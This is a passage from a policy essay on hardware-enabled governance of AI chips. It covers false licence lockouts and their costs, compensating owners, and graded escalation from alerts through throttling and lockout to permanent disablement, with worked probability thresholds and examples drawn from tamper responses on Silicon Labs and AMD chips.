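A false lock does far less harm if the operator can replace the chip quickly. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run that used 480 chips in 60 servers, with four more servers in reserve. When hardware failed, which happened almost every week, the team swapped in a spare server and restarted from the last saved version of the model. The same method would work for a false lock if the spare already had a valid licence, but it would fail if a shared fault had locked the spares too.

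Meta's run shows how much time quick recovery saves. More than 90% of its 54 days went to effective training, so its 419 unexpected interruptions took less than 19 minutes each on average, or about 5,000 chip-hours each across 16,384 chips. If the whole run had to wait two days for an authoriser to unlock one chip, it would lose about 786,000 chip-hours, more than 150 times as much.

At 19 minutes each, the 88 false locks expected at a daily rate of 0.01% would take up about 2% of the run. Petrie and Aarne guessed that an added cost of 1% to 2% would usually be a significant burden, so 0.01% seems close to the highest rate that operators of large clusters would accept, even with good spares. A daily rate of one in a million would take up almost none of the run.

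Advance warning would reduce the loss further. If a chip warned its operator several hours before its licence ran out, the operator could save the model and replace the chip during a planned stop. *TrainMover* distinguishes planned interruptions, such as maintenance, from crashes without notice, and says that the Llama 3 run was interrupted at least once a day for maintenance or similar reasons.

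An owner who cannot get a new licence needs a way to appeal, and the evidence required depends on the check. An appeal against a failed location check could be based on an IAPS proposal for officials to pick chips at random and require their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. The owner could offer to do the same with a few of the affected chips, chosen by the authoriser. IAPS warns that owners could put false serial numbers on other chips, so officials would also need to power up each chip and check its signed identity.

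IAPS also suggests that the government keep a reserve of chips to lend out, so that the owner doesn't lose capacity in the meantime. Data centres already know how to swap chips. IAPS cites a study of 1,056 chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. But a daily false-lock rate of 0.01% would affect eight times as many chips each year, so the government might need a large reserve.

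A workload classifier's decision would be harder to appeal, since the owner might have to reveal what the chip was doing. A company that runs confidential models for its customers might prefer to accept the lock.

### Who pays for a mistake?

Under current proposals, the owner would bear most of the loss from a false lock. IAPS expects chipmakers to update the firmware and set up the servers for location checks, but the owner would still lose the use of a chip that locked by mistake. Petrie treats how authorisers decide as outside the scope of his paper, and O'Gara and colleagues list cost and operational impact among the open challenges. None of these proposals seems to include compensation for false locks.

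The error rate depends partly on how readily someone sets a check to fail. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false positives in order to miss fewer runs, while a cloud company would prefer not to flag its legitimate customers. A regulator that pays nothing for its mistakes has little reason to reduce false positives. If it had to compensate the owner for each false lock, it would have a reason to reduce false locks and to measure how often they happen.

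Compensation for two days' loss of a single chip would be about $40, because a chip that costs $37,500 and lasts five years loses about $20 of its value a day. For a stalled run on 16,384 chips, it would be about $670,000, before counting electricity, staff and lost customers. The authoriser would have to decide in advance whether it owed the owner for one chip or for all the chips that had to wait. If it paid only for the locked chip, the owner would bear the largest losses, but paying for the whole cluster would reward operators who kept no spares. As a compromise, the authoriser could pay for the whole cluster only for as long as it takes to swap in a spare.

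The authoriser also needs to know whom to pay. In 2007, Galli's publication asked Microsoft whether it would compensate its customers. A spokesperson replied that Microsoft's privacy rules stopped it from keeping information about customers during validation, so it could not contact them individually. Microsoft apologised on its blog and forums instead. An authoriser that issues a separate licence for each chip would already know which chips it had refused, and could pay their owners without waiting for a claim.

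## How should responses escalate?

An authoriser could reduce the harm from its mistakes by starting with a mild response and moving to a stronger one as evidence builds up. An escalation ladder is an ordered set of responses, with rules for moving from milder to stronger ones and back. Some ordinary chips already have parts of a ladder, but nobody seems to have published a complete one for AI chips.

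### What the proposals for AI chips contain

Most proposals describe separate responses without rules for moving between them. CNAS's December 2024 working paper lists location checks, bandwidth limits and licences, each with its own purpose. It says a chip "throttles or turns off" when its licence runs out, but doesn't specify which. Ansari mentions a proposal for "region locking", which would disable a chip if nobody could verify its location, so a missing reply would lead straight to a lockout.

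A few designs link one check to another. CNAS (2024) would use operating licences to enforce other rules, for example when a chip's user refuses a legally required verification. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an owner could receive new licences only after auditors see evidence that the chip's recent work followed the rules. Both designs escalate in two steps, from a demand for proof to a lockout.

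Al Ramiah and colleagues would normally approve renewals automatically, but refuse them if, for example, a chip had moved to a prohibited country. The penalties they propose for companies escalate more gradually. A cloud provider that failed to check its customers' identities could face fines at first, and later a ban on access or even prosecution.

The Princeton paper *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* makes the clearest argument for a graded response on the chip itself. It calls for "a continuous response proportional to the uncertainty of the threat". This presumably means proportional to how likely the threat is, since the literal reading would make the response harshest when officials know least. The paper argues that a full shutdown assumes the threat is certain and severe, while throttling gives officials time to investigate. But it leaves detection to others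 and gives no rule for choosing between half speed and one-eighth.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a more numerical scheme, though it applies to customers instead of chips. According to Ansari, cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The EU's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching that threshold takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. A customer running 10,000 chips continuously would trigger a 50% warning after about two weeks and reach the threshold after about four.

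These warnings are based on how close a customer is to a legal limit, which is easier to judge than why a check failed. A customer could also split the work between several cloud companies so that none of them saw the total.

Nvidia's virtual GPU licensing already tightens restrictions on an unlicensed machine over time, but it does so regardless of why the licence is missing.

The gap may exist partly because engineers and lawyers have divided the subject between them. *How to Catch a GPU* separates an agreement's technical mechanisms from the institutions that resolve disputes and penalise violations, and covers only the mechanisms. An escalation ladder needs both mechanisms and institutions, because someone has to decide when a failed check counts as a violation.

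### Ladders already built into other chips

Silicon Labs makes small wireless chips for connected devices. Its *Tamper Responses* describes five ways a security processor on the chip can respond when a tamper sensor triggers.

| Level | Response | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignore | None |
| 1 | Interrupt | Signals the main processor, which can look up which sensor triggered |
| 2 | Filter | Adds one to a counter |
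| 4 | Reset | Restarts the chip |
| 7 | Erase | Destroys the chip's permanent configuration, so that it never starts again |

The company has reserved the missing numbers. The levels are mostly cumulative, so a sensor set to level 2 also sends the interrupt, and erasure also resets the chip.

The filter lets the chip escalate. A single trigger may only be electrical noise, so the chip counts triggers and clears the count at regular intervals. If the count reaches a threshold before it is cleared, the chip produces a further response, which can be an interrupt, a reset or erasure. The threshold can be any power of two from 2 to 256, and the interval can last from 32 milliseconds to about 795 days. In Silicon Labs' example, the chip responds when it counts 32 triggers in a 1.024-second interval.

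Counting sensor triggers before reacting can prevent many false alarms. If noise triggers a sensor at random, once every ten intervals on average, a chip that reacted to every trigger would react in about 10% of intervals. A threshold of two triggers per interval would reduce that to about 0.5%, and a threshold of four to about one interval in 260,000. Like repeated location checks, however, counting does not prevent false alarms from a lasting fault. A loose connector that triggers the sensor 50 times a minute would reach the threshold as quickly as an attack.

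All the sensors set to level 2 share one counter. Weak signals from several sensors can therefore add up to a strong one, but so can unrelated faults. The count returns to zero whenever the chip restarts. That is acceptable when the owner wants the protection, but the owner of a governed chip could restart it to clear the count. A governed chip would therefore need to keep its count in protected memory.

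Silicon Labs recommends erasure only when the device "believes that it is under an actual attack", for example after several voltage glitches in a short time. A reset is much milder, and on most of these chips the software can then identify which sensor caused it.

AMD's *PLM Secure Lockdown Flow* (2025) covers the company's Versal chips, which combine processors with reprogrammable circuits. For each kind of tamper event, the customer can choose an interrupt, a reset, a lockdown, or a lockdown that also disconnects the chip's inputs and outputs. The customer can also have the chip erase a stored key alongside any of these. If the customer selects several of the main responses, the chip carries out only the strongest. AMD describes no counter that would move the chip from one response to the next.

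AMD's full lockdown also depends on its mildest response, an interrupt sent to the firmware. The code built permanently into the chip can clear only the part that manages the others, so it uses the interrupt to have the firmware clear the rest. The firmware looks up the customer's chosen response, clears the other parts and then starts the final stage. An intruder who had already taken over the firmware could presumably block these steps. A governed chip's strongest responses should therefore not rely on firmware that an attacker may already have changed.

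### When is a stronger response worth its cost?

A simple rule for choosing a response compares the harm it would prevent with the harm it might do by mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a failed check reflects a real violation, *H* the harm that the response would then prevent, and *C* its cost to an innocent user. On average, the response prevents *pH* of harm and imposes (1 − *p*)*C* of cost. It is worth making when

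*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

The authoriser should compare each response on the ladder with the one below it. *H* is then the additional harm that the stronger response prevents, and *C* is its additional cost.

Suppose a chip costs $37,500 and loses about $20 in value a day. The authoriser values the harm from a diverted chip at $100 per day of full-speed work, and an investigation takes 30 days. An alert costs an honest company $100 in staff time and ends any misuse 30 days earlier than if nobody had noticed. Throttling slows the chip to 20% of normal speed. Locking it instead costs an honest company $120 more in lost computing, plus $480 for urgent work that a throttled chip could have finished.

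| Response, compared with the one above | Additional harm prevented (*H*) | Additional cost if innocent (*C*) | Worth making if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | $3,000 | $100 | 3% |
| Throttle to 20% | $2,400 | $480 | 17% |
| Lockout | $600 | $600 | 50% |
| Permanent disablement | $1,800 | $36,900 | 95% |

The last row assumes a 1% chance that a violator would defeat the lock and use the chip for the rest of its five-year life. Disablement needs the strongest evidence because the lock has already stopped the chip, so destroying the chip prevents little further harm. It also costs an innocent owner nearly the whole price of the chip, and the mistake can't be corrected if, say, a repair log turns up three weeks later.

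If the violator had a 50% chance of defeating the lock, the threshold for disabling the chip would fall from 95% to 29%. This is the best argument for destroying a chip after a break-in, when the intruder may be about to reach the lock.

The thresholds also depend on an estimate of harm, which nobody can measure well. If the authoriser put the harm at $1,000 a day, the threshold for throttling would fall from 17% to 2%. Officials could justify almost any response by exaggerating the harm, so they should publish their figure before they need to use it.

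The disruption caused by a response varies just as much. If 16,384 chips in a training run had to wait for one throttled chip throughout the investigation, the threshold for throttling it would be above 99.9%, but in practice the operator would swap in a spare.

The same rule can test the Princeton team's case for slowing chips by degrees. If the harm prevented and the cost to innocent users both rise in proportion to the slowdown, an intermediate speed is never best. In the example, without the charge for urgent work, each 1% cut in speed would prevent $1 of harm a day and cost an innocent user 20 cents. The authoriser should then stop the chip completely if *p* is above 17% and leave it alone if *p* is lower.

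Intermediate speeds make sense when the harm to an innocent user rises faster than the slowdown, because users can tolerate a short delay more easily than a complete stop. Suppose that a complete stop would harm an innocent user as much as it would reduce the harm from a violator, and that the harm to the innocent user rises with the square of the slowdown. The best cut in speed is then *p*/(2(1 − *p*)), which is 12.5% when *p* is 20%, 50% when *p* is 50%, and a complete stop once *p* reaches 67%. This pattern fits a hospital that can wait a little longer for each scan, but not a large training run, where even a small slowdown in one chip can delay all the others.

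### One chip, three failures

The following ladder is an illustration, not a published proposal. It applies the thresholds in the table to one chip at the cloud company near the border. The chip misses a location check, then a licence renewal, and then reports that somebody has opened its enclosure.

Suppose smugglers have diverted 2% of all chips, so the odds that a given chip is diverted start at 2 to 98. Each failure multiplies those odds by how many times more often it happens to diverted chips than to others. Chips that haven't been diverted also miss checks quite often, so the example uses a factor of five for each missed check or renewal, and ten for an unexplained opening.

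| Failure | Ratio | Odds of a violation | Probability | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed location check | 5 | 10 to 98 | 9% | Alert |
| Missed licence renewal | 5 | 50 to 98 | 34% | Throttle to 20% |
| Opened enclosure | 10 | 500 to 98 | 84% | Lockout |

After the missed location check, the company receives an alert and can look for a damaged cable. After the missed renewal, the chip slows down but can still finish urgent work. When the enclosure opens, the chip locks and erases its data keys, and the authoriser sends an inspector. The owner can replace the erased keys.

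Multiplying the ratios is only correct if the failures have separate causes. If a digger cut the cable and caused both the missed location check and the missed renewal, the renewal adds almost no new evidence, and the probability should stay near 9%. The authoriser could offer to deliver the licence by another route, and count the missed renewal as new evidence only if the company did not accept. If the company had announced a repair before opening the enclosure, the third ratio might be close to one and the chip could stay throttled.

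The third step is the hardest to settle. A probability of 84% is too low for permanent disablement if the lock is 99% reliable. But the rule would favour disablement if the intruder had more than about a 4% chance of defeating the lock and keeping the chip in use for years. Although nobody has measured that chance for an accelerator, it would be small if an inspector could arrive within days and could easily exceed 4% in a country that inspectors cannot enter.

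The right response also depends on how common diversion is. If smugglers had diverted only 0.2% of chips, the same three failures would put the probability that a chip was diverted at 1%, 5% and 33%. Those probabilities would justify no response, then an alert, then a throttle.

The authoriser could work out the responses in advance and load them into the chip as a table of events, so the chip would not have to calculate them. AMD's customers similarly choose a response for each kind of tampering. The authoriser could update the table when its estimates changed.

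### Does a ladder give violators time?

Suppose a smuggler diverts 10,000 chips, and the ladder allows a week at full speed after the alert and then 30 days at 20%. In that time, the chips could do the equivalent of 13 days' work at full speed, or about 3.1 million chip-hours. That is 45% of the 6.9 million chip-hours in the earlier example of a model at the EU's threshold. A lockout at the first missed check would prevent nearly all of this work.

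This is a serious drawback, and shorter deadlines reduce it only by giving honest companies less time to respond. Throttling chips to 1% of normal speed instead of 20% would reduce it more, bringing the total down to about 1.8 million chip-hours, nearly all from the first week.

The authoriser could also assume more harm per chip when many chips fail together, since 10,000 chips can train a model that one chip can't. That would lower every threshold. But a fault in the authoriser's own servers would also look like 10,000 chips failing at once, so the authoriser should test those servers first.

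Escalation does not have to start with the mildest response. If a chip registered in Malaysia gave a fast, correctly signed reply to a server in a forbidden country, the authoriser would have strong evidence that the chip had been moved, and could lock it without first sending an alert or throttling it. Gradual steps suit cases where evidence is missing, such as an unanswered check, because they give an honest owner time to supply it.

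### Do mild steps warn the violator?

An alert gives a smuggler time to move the chips or destroy records before an inspector arrives. The smuggler knows the chips are in the wrong place but may not know that anyone has noticed. A throttle is an even clearer sign of detection, because the owner can measure it.

Secret alerts would avoid this, but an honest company cannot repair a cable if nobody tells it that its chip has stopped responding. One compromise is to send the same automatic notice to any owner whose chip misses a check, but keep the investigation private. Honest owners would receive these notices too, so a notice would not reveal whether officials suspected anything.

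Publishing thresholds can also help people evade them. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a customer who knew that the first warning came at 50% could stop at 49% and move to another cloud company. Similarly, the owner of a governed chip who knew that two missed checks led to a throttle could deliberately miss one at a time. The authoriser could publish the responses and the grounds for each, so that owners could challenge mistakes, while randomising the timing of the checks.

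### Who decides each step?

If officials can choose whether to escalate a response, companies and governments will pressure them. A large customer might ask for more time, and a minister might want a rival country's chips locked on weak evidence. Fixed rules are harder to influence, but they leave no room to judge whether a check failed because of an earthquake or a faulty update. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that discretionary enforcement could supplement international agreements based on a set of rules.

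For the cloud company's chip, it would be sensible to automate the steps that are easy to reverse. The chip could use its internal table to trigger the alert and the throttle. The lockout after an opened enclosure would also have to be automatic, because an intruder could reach the circuits before an official had read the report. An official would then have to confirm the lockout within a day or two or release the chip. Only an inspector's findings, reviewed by someone outside the investigating agency, would justify permanently disabling the chip.

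The process for changing the rules also needs protection. An official who couldn't lock a particular chip might be able to lower the threshold for locking all chips. Petrie and Aarne would let the rules in a FlexHEG device change only if enough of a set of named parties approved, and different kinds of change could need different parties. This could make it easier to soften a response on the ladder than to add a harsher one.

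Shared decisions can stall, however. Ansari notes that proposals to require several countries' agreement before disabling a chip exist only as concepts, and lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question for shared control of training runs. With a dead man's switch, if the parties fail to agree, no new licence arrives and the chip moves to its most severe response.

To hold a chip at a middle step, the authoriser has to keep sending it something, such as small licences each worth a fifth of the usual daily allowance. If the chip meters clock cycles, the owner could run it at full speed for 4.8 hours a day. If the designer added logic to cap the chip's performance counters at values in the licence, as RAND suggested for the H100, the chip could run at 20% all day instead. A single licensing system could then provide normal use, a throttle and a lockout.

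### How a chip returns to normal

New evidence can lower the odds of diversion in the same way that it raised them. Suppose the odds are 50 to 98 after the missed renewal. The company then repairs its cable, and the chip sends a fast reply to a server beside its registered data centre. A diverted chip could hardly do this unless someone had copied its key. If such a reply is 100 times rarer among diverted chips than among others, the odds fall to 0.5 to 98, a probability of about 0.5%. The authoriser could then renew the licence and lift the throttle automatically, without asking the company for further proof.

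The same reply would be much weaker evidence after an unexplained opening, because the intruder might have copied that key. An inspector would have to examine the chip and its enclosure, and the maker might have to install a new identity key before the authoriser unlocked it. Recovery also varies on Silicon Labs' chips, though on a smaller scale. The tamper counter clears by itself, but a chip that enters diagnostic mode after repeated resets stays there until a power-on or pin reset.

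Old failures should also lapse once a chip has passed enough later checks. Otherwise, an honest owner's chip that missed one location check in its first year and one renewal in its fourth would reach the same 34% as the chip in the example, and slow down because of two faults the owner had long since repaired.
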